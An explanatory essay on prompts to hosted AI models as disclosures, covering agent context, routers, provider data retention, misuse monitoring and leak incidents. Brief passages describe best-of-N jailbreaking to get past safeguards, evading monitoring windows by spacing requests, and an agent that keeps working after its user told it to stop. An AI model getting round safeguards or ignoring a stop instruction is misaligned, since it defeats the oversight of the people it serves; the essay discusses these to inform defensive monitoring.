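# Treating prompts as disclosures, and what that implies for access to frontier AI models

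## What an organisation sends when it uses an outside AI model

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Most organisations rent access to the best ones from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on computers it controls and lets customers reach it over the internet. Everything a customer sends in one request is the *prompt*, and the company that receives it is the *provider*. Treating prompts as disclosures means taking the view that each request gives information to an outside party, much as emailing the same text to a consultant would, and that an organisation should decide beforehand what may be sent.

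Whether a prompt counts as a disclosure matters most where the law already limits who may see the information in it. Suppose an engineer at a US turbine manufacturer has a process sheet for engine blades, the document that tells the shop floor how to make the part. The sheet is subject to export control, which means that US law restricts which foreign people and companies may receive it, even inside the United States. The engineer attaches the sheet to a request in the company's AI assistant and types one sentence asking for a tidier version. Whether the company has disclosed the sheet, and to whom, depends first on what information left the company and where it went.

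### More than the typed sentence

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's request as including the typed words and any documents, images and code sent with them. The user chooses those attachments in an ordinary chat window, but mostly doesn't when using an agent, a program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools for opening files, searching and running commands.

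*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends to the model. Codex puts the user's sentence at the end of a much longer prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, any notes that the user or company has written for it, and the name of the folder it is working in. The model's output may be a reply or a command, such as one that prints the contents of a file. If it is a command, the program runs it on the user's machine, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message, and one turn can involve hundreds of commands. A file that the agent opened early on is therefore sent again with each later request, until the program condenses the conversation to save space.

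Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives example token counts for a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A token is a word or part of a word. About 7,850 tokens have already loaded before the user types a request to fix a login bug. More than half of those are Anthropic's instructions, but the rest includes the project's notes and things the agent wrote down in earlier sessions. The agent then opens four source files (6,900 tokens), searches the code (600) and runs the tests (1,200). The user sees about one line on the screen for each step. By the end of this first task, the session holds nearly 20,000 tokens, of which the user typed 45.

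Later in the same example, the agent gives a research task to a helper agent, which reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns only a 420-token summary to the main session. The provider still received all 6,100 tokens, because the model had to process them. An agent could send far more, since Anthropic now offers models that accept a million tokens at once, the length of several long books.

So the turbine engineer may have sent much more than one sheet. An assistant with access to the shared drive might look for the house template, open two earlier revisions to compare wording, and pull in a related sheet to match its style, though nobody typed or attached any of these. In *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, a lawyers' guide to protecting trade secrets, Vinti and Choy (2026) conclude that companies can no longer just control what employees type, and must also define what their AI systems may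 retrieve, combine and transmit. Some agents also run away from the user's machine. When a developer uses Claude Code through the web, the service copies the whole code repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

### From the laptop to the provider

The prompt leaves the laptop encrypted with TLS, which also protects online banking. TLS protects data only while it travels between the two ends of a connection, so every machine on the route where an encrypted connection ends holds the prompt in plain text.

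It starts at the laptop, where Claude Code also keeps session transcripts in plain text. Anyone who gets into the machine can read them.

Many companies then send the traffic through a gateway, a server of their own that checks who the employee is and forwards the request using the company's account. Anthropic says the gateway puts budgets, usage tracking and audit logging in one place, and that a company can have it log every model request. At this stage, only the company's own administrators could read the prompt. The turbine maker's prompt is still inside the firm, but an administrator may well not be on the list of people allowed to see blade documents.

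Some customers use a router, a service that passes each request to one of many providers. OpenRouter, which runs one, tells users that their prompts go through "multiple touchpoints". By default it does not store prompts, but it screens requests in transit for child sexual abuse material and sorts a small sample of prompts into categories, both of which require readable text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router has this access by design. It ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so during the request it holds the prompt, the answer, the results of the agent's tools and any passwords among them, all unencrypted. A dishonest operator could copy the passwords, or alter a command before it reaches the customer's machine, where the agent would run it. Xie and colleagues built a router that handles the text inside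 a sealed hardware compartment that the operator cannot access. It blocked every attack they tried and added about six milliseconds per request. This is a good fix for the router, but the provider still receives the full prompt, and the design assumes that the provider is honest.

An organisation can also use a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models made by other companies. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that, for earlier models, prompts had stayed within AWS and the model's maker never saw them. When Claude Fable 5 arrived that month, customers had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, where staff could review them. AWS's *Data retention* now states that Amazon does not share content with model makers, but AWS itself keeps the traffic for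 Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Its staff may review traffic that automatic classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A company that approved Bedrock in the spring would have had to check again in both the summer and the autumn to know who could read its prompts. Access also differs between platforms, and Anthropic lists Microsoft's Foundry as a service that sends requests on to Anthropic's infrastructure.

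The request finally reaches the provider, where more than one company often handles it. Cloudflare, a network company, decrypts requests for OpenAI when they are sent to its US and European regional addresses. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may then hold prompts and answers for a limited time. If the request calls an outside tool server, that server's policies, not OpenAI's, cover the data sent there.

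### Why the model needs readable text

A customer can't use ordinary encryption to hide the sheet from the provider, because encryption destroys the patterns the model needs to calculate its reply. The provider's software turns the text into tokens, each a number that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary, and the model does arithmetic on those numbers. The provider therefore has to hold the text, or numbers that anyone with the vocabulary can turn back into text.

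Fully homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. It works on language models, but slowly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366 seconds on one high-end graphics processor to run a 128-token prompt through a small open model. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported about 95 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one such processor, and 25 seconds on eight. That is quick progress, but these times cover only reading the prompt, not writing a response, and 128 tokens is about a sixtieth of what Claude Code loads before its user starts typing. The method isn't practical for agents or frontier models today.

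Hardware enclaves are closer to use. An enclave is a sealed region of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into, and Xie and colleagues put one in their router. *OpenPcc* (2026), a June design for serving models from enclaves, explains that without one, a provider that controls both hardware and software can read everything, and a cloud company that rents machines to the provider can examine their memory. An enclave shuts both out. The model inside still runs on unencrypted data, according to a whitepaper that the security firm Irregular published with Anthropic. Fewer parties can read the customer's data, but the customer now relies on the chip maker and on whoever checked the code.

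Masking names and other identifying details before sending a prompt is easy, but Ganesh and colleagues review the evidence and find that attackers can often work out the missing details from what remains. Masking the process sheet has a simpler problem. Without the company's name and the part number, the sheet still describes how to make the blade, which is the part the law covers. Removing that description too would leave the model nothing to tidy.

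### Running the model in-house

The other way to keep the sheet from a provider is for an organisation to install a model on its own hardware, so that it sends no data out for processing. Vinti and Choy think that this avoids many, though not all, of the risks of vendor-hosted tools, and that most organisations choose a vendor anyway because vendors offer the latest models and features.

The remaining risks are inside the company. Vinti and Choy write that self-hosting "relocates" the risk, and their example is OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers and connect to their messages and files. Early in 2026 the project disclosed 341 malicious add-ons in its marketplace, 335 of them from a single attack. With an in-house model, the provider, the router and the network company could no longer read the turbine sheet, but the company's own administrators still could, and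 so could anyone whose add-on the agent has installed.

### How much to claim

In its weaker, practical form, the idea that a prompt is a disclosure means that an organisation should assume someone outside it can read anything it sends to an outside model. The route described above shows why, with exceptions where a provider really does offer enclaves or encrypted computation. The claim is only that outsiders can read prompts, and probably nobody ever looks at most of them.

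The strong claim is that an organisation should treat sending a prompt to an outside AI model as legally the same as giving a document to a third party, with the same permissions, agreements and records it would need for a consultant or supplier. Whether this is right is not an engineering question, because each body of law has its own test for when a disclosure has happened.

One objection to the strong claim is that a provider is only a tool or, in data protection terms, a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on the customer's behalf and on the customer's instructions. Companies already keep their email and drawings on rented servers without regarding that as giving them away, and on this view using a model is no different. OpenAI takes this position in its documentation ("Your data is your data") and adds that it does not train on what business customers send through its programming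 interface unless they opt in. Vinti and Choy partly agree. They consider enterprise tools safe to use with trade secrets under good contracts and sensible internal rules, and see the danger mainly in careless use and in free public tools whose terms let the provider train on the inputs and pass them on.

This position is probably right for much everyday business information. But providers, unlike a filing cabinet, read what they hold for a purpose of their own, which is to catch misuse. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw its no-storage arrangement from particular customers for particular models, on written notice, where it needs to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then review flagged content. In the Bedrock episode, as InfoQ reported, Anthropic was formally a sub-processor (a subcontractor in data-protection terms), yet the regulated customers still had to reopen their contracts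 and work out again whether they could use the model at all. Anthropic's status defined its duties, but reviewers could still read customers' content.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a given restriction is for. If the legal test is whether the owner took reasonable care of a secret, a good contract with the provider helps a lot. But some restrictions, including the one on the turbine sheet, limit who may receive the information. A promise of confidentiality doesn't satisfy these, because the people receiving the information may not be allowed to have it, however discreet they are.

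### The answer discloses something too

So far the information has moved from the customer to the provider. The model's reply moves the other way, and it can contain things the customer did not know. Models learn a great deal of technical material in training, and on some subjects a government or the provider may object to a particular customer getting it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 appeared on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off every user's access to both, citing a US export-control directive. The directive concerned access to the models, not what customers might send. AWS has since restored Fable 5 to its list.

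When the model runs as an agent, the two flows feed each other, because the model's reply is often a command to open another file, and that file's contents go out in the next prompt. The flows can still differ greatly in value. The engineer's request to tidy the sheet sends out nearly everything of value and brings back the same sheet with better headings. But if the engineer then asks why a batch of blades keeps failing inspection, a reply that explains the cause may contain manufacturing know-how of the kind that export law controls, and the company has to consider which of its staff may read it.

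## What providers keep, who can read it, and for how long

The provider handles the customer's prompt and the model's reply, and its data terms usually cover both. Providers often summarize those terms with a phrase such as "we protect your data". Even when that is true, the turbine manufacturer may still not know what happens to its process sheet after the model has tidied it.

The manufacturer needs to ask whether the provider stores the sheet, whether the provider's staff can read it, whether the provider trains new models on it, and what can override the answers, such as a court order or a safety investigation. A provider that never trains on a customer's prompts may still keep them for a month, and one that stores nothing still runs safety software on incoming prompts. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide for buyers by the consultancy Convective, notes that OpenAI's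 promise that customer content is not available to its "personnel" covers people, while its automated systems still process the content.

### Consumer and business accounts

Providers make their strongest promises to businesses. The best known is zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI offers it to approved business customers, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* notes that it doesn't apply to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI also promises not to train on data from its API (the programming interface) or ChatGPT's business plans unless the customer opts in, according to its *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*.

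Anthropic also applies extra retention and access rules to six models because it considers them more dangerous if misused. Its *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable, which any business can buy, and the same versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Other Claude models stay under the customer's existing retention terms.

The table gives the terms in force in late November 2026.

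| Account | Does the provider store prompts? | Can people read them? | Does it train on them? | What overrides this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer: ChatGPT | Yes; no ZDR | Yes, contractors read some chats | Uses reviewers' ratings of real chats to improve models | Court orders |
| Consumer: Claude | Yes, for safety purposes | Yes, in human review | Uses human review to improve models | Longer storage of flagged content |
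| Business: OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days, plus whatever a feature saves | Yes, when reviewing suspected misuse | No, unless the customer opts in | Legal duties; need to prevent harm |
| Business: OpenAI API with ZDR | No, apart from a short-lived cache and features that must save data | No, except suspected child abuse images | No, unless the customer opts in | Written notice withdrawing ZDR for a model; legal duties |
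| Business: Claude Covered Models, default | At least 30 days | Only flagged conversations, or at the customer's request | No, without explicit permission | Safety investigations; legal duties |
| Business: Claude Fable with temporary ZDR | No | Nothing stored to read | No, without explicit permission | Anthropic may change or withdraw the arrangement |
| Business: Claude Covered Models through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry | At least 30 days by default | Flagged conversations | No, without explicit permission | Same as for Claude bought directly |

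Anthropic's rules for Covered Models apply on every platform that offers them, including those of Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude, but where the data is stored varies by platform. According to *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the Anthropic help page that introduced the rules, data retained through Google's platform stays in the customer's Google Cloud environment. For Microsoft's Foundry, which forwards requests to Anthropic, Anthropic says only that customers set retention for each Azure subscription.

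Customers may also be keeping copies of prompts unintentionally in their own application logs, request traces and diagnostic records, which a provider's zero data retention (ZDR) agreement doesn't cover. For customers who want no retention when they use OpenAI's models through Azure, the advice on Microsoft's question-and-answer site is to keep prompts out of those records.

### People who read consumer chats

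*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and help improve the model's answers. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible replies.

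The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes shows a summary of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, which can include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first uses a model to remove personal information from the conversations, but concedes that the model makes mistakes. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

There is strong evidence that contractors read some ChatGPT conversations. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts, and OpenAI described its filtering in response. The report doesn't establish what share of conversations the contractors read, but it is probably small, given that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

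This is separate from safety review, in which people look at conversations that may involve serious harm. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* provides for outside firms to help review flagged content too, and for the platform they use to keep samples during the review.

The turbine manufacturer's problem is an engineer who finds the company's assistant slow and pastes the process sheet into a personal ChatGPT account instead. OpenAI's filter might remove the engineer's name and the plant's address, but it looks for personal information, which doesn't include the instructions for making the blade. If the chat reached the review queue, a contractor whose nationality the manufacturer doesn't know could read those instructions.

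### OpenAI's logs

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of storage for business customers who use its API. One is abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps to find customers who use the models for harm. These logs can contain prompts, replies, and the results of software that sorts them by risk. By default, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

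The other kind is application state, the data a feature has to save to work, such as a conversation. OpenAI's main interface for building agents, the Responses API, saves response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off.

Customers can apply for OpenAI's approval to use either of two stricter arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes the customer's content from the abuse logs but leaves every feature working, including those that save data. Under ZDR, OpenAI excludes the content from the logs and also ignores any instruction in the customer's code to store a response from its two main text interfaces. Customers who get either arrangement become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

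If the manufacturer's staff and agents send 10,000 prompts a day and the provider deletes each one after 30 days, the provider will hold 300,000 prompts at any time after the first month. A thief who broke into the logs then would get a month of the company's prompts, whereas under ZDR the thief would mostly get what passed through during the break-in.

If the average prompt were 20,000 tokens, about what Claude Code had gathered by the end of the small login fix, the logs would hold 6 billion tokens. Much of that would be text that agents had sent repeatedly, probably including many copies of the process sheet.

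### What zero data retention leaves out

The largest gap in ZDR is features that cannot work without storage. At OpenAI these include uploaded files, saved conversations, batch jobs, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples) and vector stores (searchable indexes of documents). Some keep data until the customer deletes it, and can do so even when the account has ZDR. The older Assistants feature keeps data indefinitely unless the customer deletes it, and for another 30 days after deletion.

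So two engineers at the manufacturer could use the same model through the same ZDR account, and OpenAI might keep the sheet in one case but not the other. One engineer puts the text of the sheet straight into a request, and OpenAI doesn't keep it afterwards. The other uses a tool that first uploads the sheet through the file interface, where it stays until somebody deletes it or it expires. Whoever wrote the tool chose how to send the sheet, and neither engineer would see the difference on the screen.

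Providers keep cached data for a shorter time. When a model reads a prompt, it computes many intermediate numbers, and saving them makes the next request cheaper if it begins with the same text, as an agent's requests nearly always do. OpenAI may store these numbers, encrypted, on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours. With GPT-5.5, asking to keep them only in short-term memory returns an error. Other data is kept for even less time. A long request that runs in the background stays on disk for roughly ten minutes, and a temporary machine that runs code for the model can hold files until it expires.

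OpenAI scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image that may match for a person to check, whatever arrangement the customer has. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires providers to report such material. The scan will rarely flag images from a company that sends only drawings of turbine blades, although it can be wrong.

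OpenAI can withdraw ZDR in two ways. Safety Retention, the withdrawal described earlier, lets its staff read flagged content. Under Private Retention, the milder version, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it. OpenAI must give written notice before doing either, so a company that approved a model because of ZDR should make sure the notice reaches someone who knows why ZDR mattered.

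Customers can also supply their own encryption keys. Under OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management, OpenAI generates a key that encrypts the customer's stored content, and the customer's own key system holds a master key that protects it. A thief who copied saved files and conversations would also need the master key to read them. The encryption doesn't hide a prompt while the model is processing it.

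Providers make separate promises about location. OpenAI lets customers choose among ten regions for stored data, but in seven of them, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it doesn't promise to run the model in the same region. A British company can store its data in Britain and still have a prompt processed, and briefly held, somewhere else.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced a stricter retention rule for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It would keep every prompt and reply for 30 days, on every platform that sold the models. Consumers saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their chats for safety purposes, but the rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

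Anthropic attached limits to the rule. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only if Anthropic's systems have flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing. The reviewers use a tool that blocks copying and downloading and records every access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, except for anything it must keep for a safety investigation or a legal duty.

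Providers can keep flagged content much longer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found that Anthropic's general policy let it keep such content for up to two years. If automated systems flagged one in a thousand of the manufacturer's 10,000 daily prompts, about 7,300 flagged prompts would build up over two years. The real rate may be quite different. Flagged prompts also aren't a random sample, and for a company that does security or biology research, they could easily be the most sensitive prompts it sends.

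Many customers had signed contracts that promised zero data retention (ZDR). According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), using one of the new models overrode such an agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. An organisation could keep ZDR for its other work, for example by putting the new models in a separate workspace or, on Microsoft's platform, a separate Azure subscription. Forrester also warned that a software supplier could start using one of the new models overnight. A manufacturer using that software might then have its prompts fall under the 30-day rule even though it had never bought Fable 5.

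Regulated companies mostly accepted the security argument for the rule but couldn't comply with it, and many businesses declined to use Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a bank that let Anthropic hold its data would be adding a trusted data vendor, so it would have to notify its customers, change contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material.

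In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might lose it business if competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models, and previewed a way to monitor for misuse without taking custody of the data. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 20 August that Anthropic planned to let enterprises hold the required records in their own cloud accounts.

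Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a scheme the company had worked out with more than 100 large customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention.

By late November the rollout was only partly complete. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. In its list of Covered Models, which by then included the versions released on 9 November, Anthropic still described EFS as arriving in phases from the autumn and offered temporary ZDR for Fable in the meantime.

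That offer covers only the customer's own internal business applications and doesn't extend to Mythos. Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Eligible customers get the offer through Anthropic or their cloud provider, or can ask for it. A company that hasn't arranged it is therefore still subject to the 30-day rule.

### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI's answer to the same problem is Private Safety Processing, which it began rolling out to API customers on 22 September. Its existing safety software still checks each request individually. The new part begins when that software refers an exchange for closer review or a sampling rule selects it.

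According to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's implementation guide, the system then encrypts the prompt and the reply and writes them to storage that the customer owns, at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must set up its storage so that nothing deletes it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a pointer to the record, but no copy of it. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

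Automated systems then examine related records together for patterns that a single request wouldn't reveal. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the text, and can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it using its own records. To appeal or show that its work was legitimate, the customer can choose to send OpenAI the relevant content.

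ZDR now includes an arrangement that keeps some prompts for 30 days in the customer's own storage. Convective considers the design careful but notes that most compliance teams don't expect this when they read "zero retention". The manufacturer would have to decide which of its administrators may open that storage, since it could contain the process sheet.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

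Anthropic's scheme is broadly similar. The customer uses Claude as usual, and the activity data needed for monitoring goes into the customer's own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The customer controls the encryption keys, the access rules and the audit log. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of stolen passwords and access keys, or of serious misuse such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

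When the systems flag something, they alert the customer, whose own staff review it. Anthropic says its employees do not need to review it. Customers had asked for this because many work under rules on who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers already have clearance. In a statement reported by Help Net Security, Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

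Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one. A company that enables only the storage option hasn't necessarily ruled out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data, and the customer needs people to handle the alerts.

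Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer and has published less than OpenAI about what, if anything, comes back to the provider. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, on the two companies' approaches in August. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

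### Whether providers need to keep prompts

The case for retention is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Software that discards each request after checking it could not link the refused attempts to the one that succeeded. In a briefing that Axios reported, Aleah Houze of OpenAI described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation on its own could come from an ordinary systems administrator.

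Of the reasons to keep longer records, protection against stolen access keys should appeal most to customers. A thief who uses the manufacturer's key harms the manufacturer, but each request looks normal on its own. An agent may also keep working after its user has told it to stop, which is visible only in a longer record.

Gogia argues, against those who want detection with no storage, that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. That seems clearly right, but it may not need to store the text. Security teams have long worked with indicators derived from data, such as a risk score for each request, and a provider could keep the scores and delete the text. However, a reviewer can't tell from a score whether the flagged person was an attacker or a security researcher. Somebody has to be able to read the original, and the dispute is largely over who that should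 be.

The choice of 30 days is less well supported. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argues for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection needs 30 days, and that it hasn't disclosed the length of the rolling window in EFS. An attacker could evade any fixed window by spacing requests far enough apart, while a longer window would burden honest customers more. Forrester noticed that a White House framework for sharing new models with the government uses the same figure, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related. The match is a weak reason for suspicion, because the framework concerns early access to models, not customers' prompts, and OpenAI also uses 30 days for its ordinary logs.

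The stronger objection is that thieves can steal the stored copy and courts can demand it. The companies also decide for themselves what counts as unsafe. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticized both for not disclosing their criteria, publishing an independent audit of their designs, or explaining how their software could scan data they claimed not to see. OpenAI has since issued a technical whitepaper and the implementation guide, but the last criticism still holds because software that searches encrypted records for misuse has to decrypt them somewhere.

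Customers therefore have to trust that the software does only what the provider says. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, proposes reducing the need for that trust with confidential computing (the sealed hardware described earlier) and remote attestation, which lets a machine prove to an outsider which software it is running. These would give customers stronger assurance than a written policy. Tetali lists problems that remain, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are a problem because a proof about the old software doesn't cover the new version.

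On balance, there is a good argument for keeping some record, but a much weaker one for having the provider hold a month of readable prompts, since Anthropic itself announced an alternative within three months. Customer custody has its own weakness, because if the customer is misusing the model, an alert sent only to the customer goes to the culprit. OpenAI partly deals with this by keeping the label and the power to cut off the account. Both companies also limit who can use these schemes, which should screen out most front companies but won't catch a criminal inside a real bank whose colleagues review alerts carelessly.

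### When a court overrides the promise

A lawsuit can force a provider to keep data past its scheduled deletion date. In 2025, during the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had already erased. Lawyers call this kind of order or duty a litigation hold. Most of the people whose chats OpenAI had to preserve were not involved in the lawsuit.

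If a court imposed a hold on the provider that keeps the manufacturer's logs, new prompts would keep arriving and none would be deleted. The store would grow from 300,000 prompts to 600,000 after another month, and to nearly 4 million after a year. The contract's 30-day limit would not prevent this, because providers' terms make an exception for legal duties.

OpenAI said that the 2025 order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it did not have their data. The best practical argument for ZDR is that it protects customers from court orders, theft and policy changes, because the provider holds none of their data. This protection depends on the provider keeping its promise, and some providers have ignored customers' zero-retention settings.

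Nobody has yet tested how a court would treat the newer arrangements, in which the records are stored in the customer's cloud account and the provider's software reads them there. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* asks whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers, and notes that neither company has addressed this. Lawsuits involving the customer itself seem like a more ordinary risk. If a rival sued the turbine manufacturer, the rival's lawyers could request the manufacturer's stored prompts much as they would request its email, and the manufacturer would have to suspend the 30-day deletion during the case.

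## Leaks of prompts: incidents and measurements

In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division began letting staff use ChatGPT, and within about three weeks three of them had sent it confidential material. According to *Economist Korea*, which reported the leaks, one engineer pasted in faulty source code and asked for a fix, another pasted in code for spotting defective equipment and asked for a better version, and a third employee transcribed a recorded meeting and asked for minutes. Samsung first capped prompts at 1,024 bytes, or roughly 170 words of English. In May it banned generative AI tools on company devices, telling staff that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users.

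These employees were doing their jobs with a tool their employer had just allowed. The cap would have stopped the transcript and most source code, but it would do little for the turbine manufacturer, because the few numbers that make a process sheet valuable fit easily into 170 words. The public evidence shows only that Samsung lost control of the material, not that an outsider ever read its code.

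Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were marked "for official use only", which the government uses for information that is sensitive but not classified. Most staff in his department couldn't open ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had obtained an exception. The agency's sensors detected the uploads and raised alerts. CISA replied that the use was short and authorised, but permission to use ChatGPT evidently didn't settle which documents he could upload.

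### Counting sensitive prompts

The best counts of how often this happens come from companies that sell software to prevent it. One of them, Harmonic Security, analysed 22.4 million prompts that its customers' staff sent to 665 AI tools during 2025. It found about 579,000 exposures of sensitive data, or 2.6 per hundred prompts. Code made up 30% of them and legal text 22%. About 17% went through personal or free accounts, which an employer can't oversee. If the turbine manufacturer's 10,000 daily prompts were typical, about 260 would contain something sensitive, and about 44 of those would go through accounts the company doesn't control.

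Cyberhaven, which tracks company data as people copy, paste and upload it, reported in 2025 that 34.8% of the company data workers put into AI tools was sensitive, up from 10.7% two years earlier. That is thirteen times Harmonic's figure, but the two percentages have different denominators. Harmonic counts all prompts, including requests for a polite email or a birthday message, while Cyberhaven counts only the company data entered, so prompts without any don't affect its figure.

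Harmonic's own figures have changed a lot too, falling from 8.5% of prompts in late 2024 to 4.4% in the spring of 2025 and then 2.6%. The drop is probably weak evidence that staff have become more careful, because the sample grew from tens of thousands of prompts to millions while people began using AI for more ordinary tasks. A more useful result is that in the spring of 2025 Harmonic found something sensitive in 22% of 20,000 uploaded files, five times the rate for prompts.

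Both firms benefit from alarming numbers and decide what counts as sensitive. Their customers are companies that were worried enough to buy the software, though people who know they are being monitored may share less. Both firms mainly count what people type, paste or upload, so they probably miss most of what AI agents open on their own.

The surveys help least with export-controlled information. Export rules don't cover some sensitive information, such as an unannounced merger, and a classifier might mistake the blade sheet, which they do cover, for ordinary shop-floor instructions.

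### Two million planted secrets

Until recently there was little evidence about who reads a prompt after a user sends it. On 19 November 2026 Dragos, a US industrial cybersecurity company, published the results of an experiment that had run since July. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company's researchers sent nearly two million prompts, each containing secrets that existed nowhere else, to widely used AI services. HD Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing computer security.

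The secrets included web links, server names, passwords and working keys to empty AWS accounts that logged all activity. Security researchers call a planted secret like this a canary. Each one appeared in only one prompt, so its use shows that someone read that prompt. The researchers can then look up which model the prompt was for, which router took it and whether the request asked for zero data retention (ZDR).

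The team also wanted to know which companies each prompt passed through. Moore describes the method as "something like traceroute for AI inference", after the standard tool that lists the machines between two points on the internet. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how it worked. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. When a router gets an error from the next company in the chain, it wraps that error in its own message, so the nested messages reveal the route. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

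The worst finding was that attackers were stealing prompts from inside three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest break-in began in mid-July. A couple of hundred AWS keys revealed the largest. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider, during a few short windows in late October, and the attacker took every request Dragos sent in those windows.

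Some of those keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic at the point where it first arrived, though KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, a retention setting couldn't have helped, because the attacker would have had the prompt before processing began. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

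An attacker inside a provider gets everything that arrives until somebody notices, and in the earliest case that could have been months.

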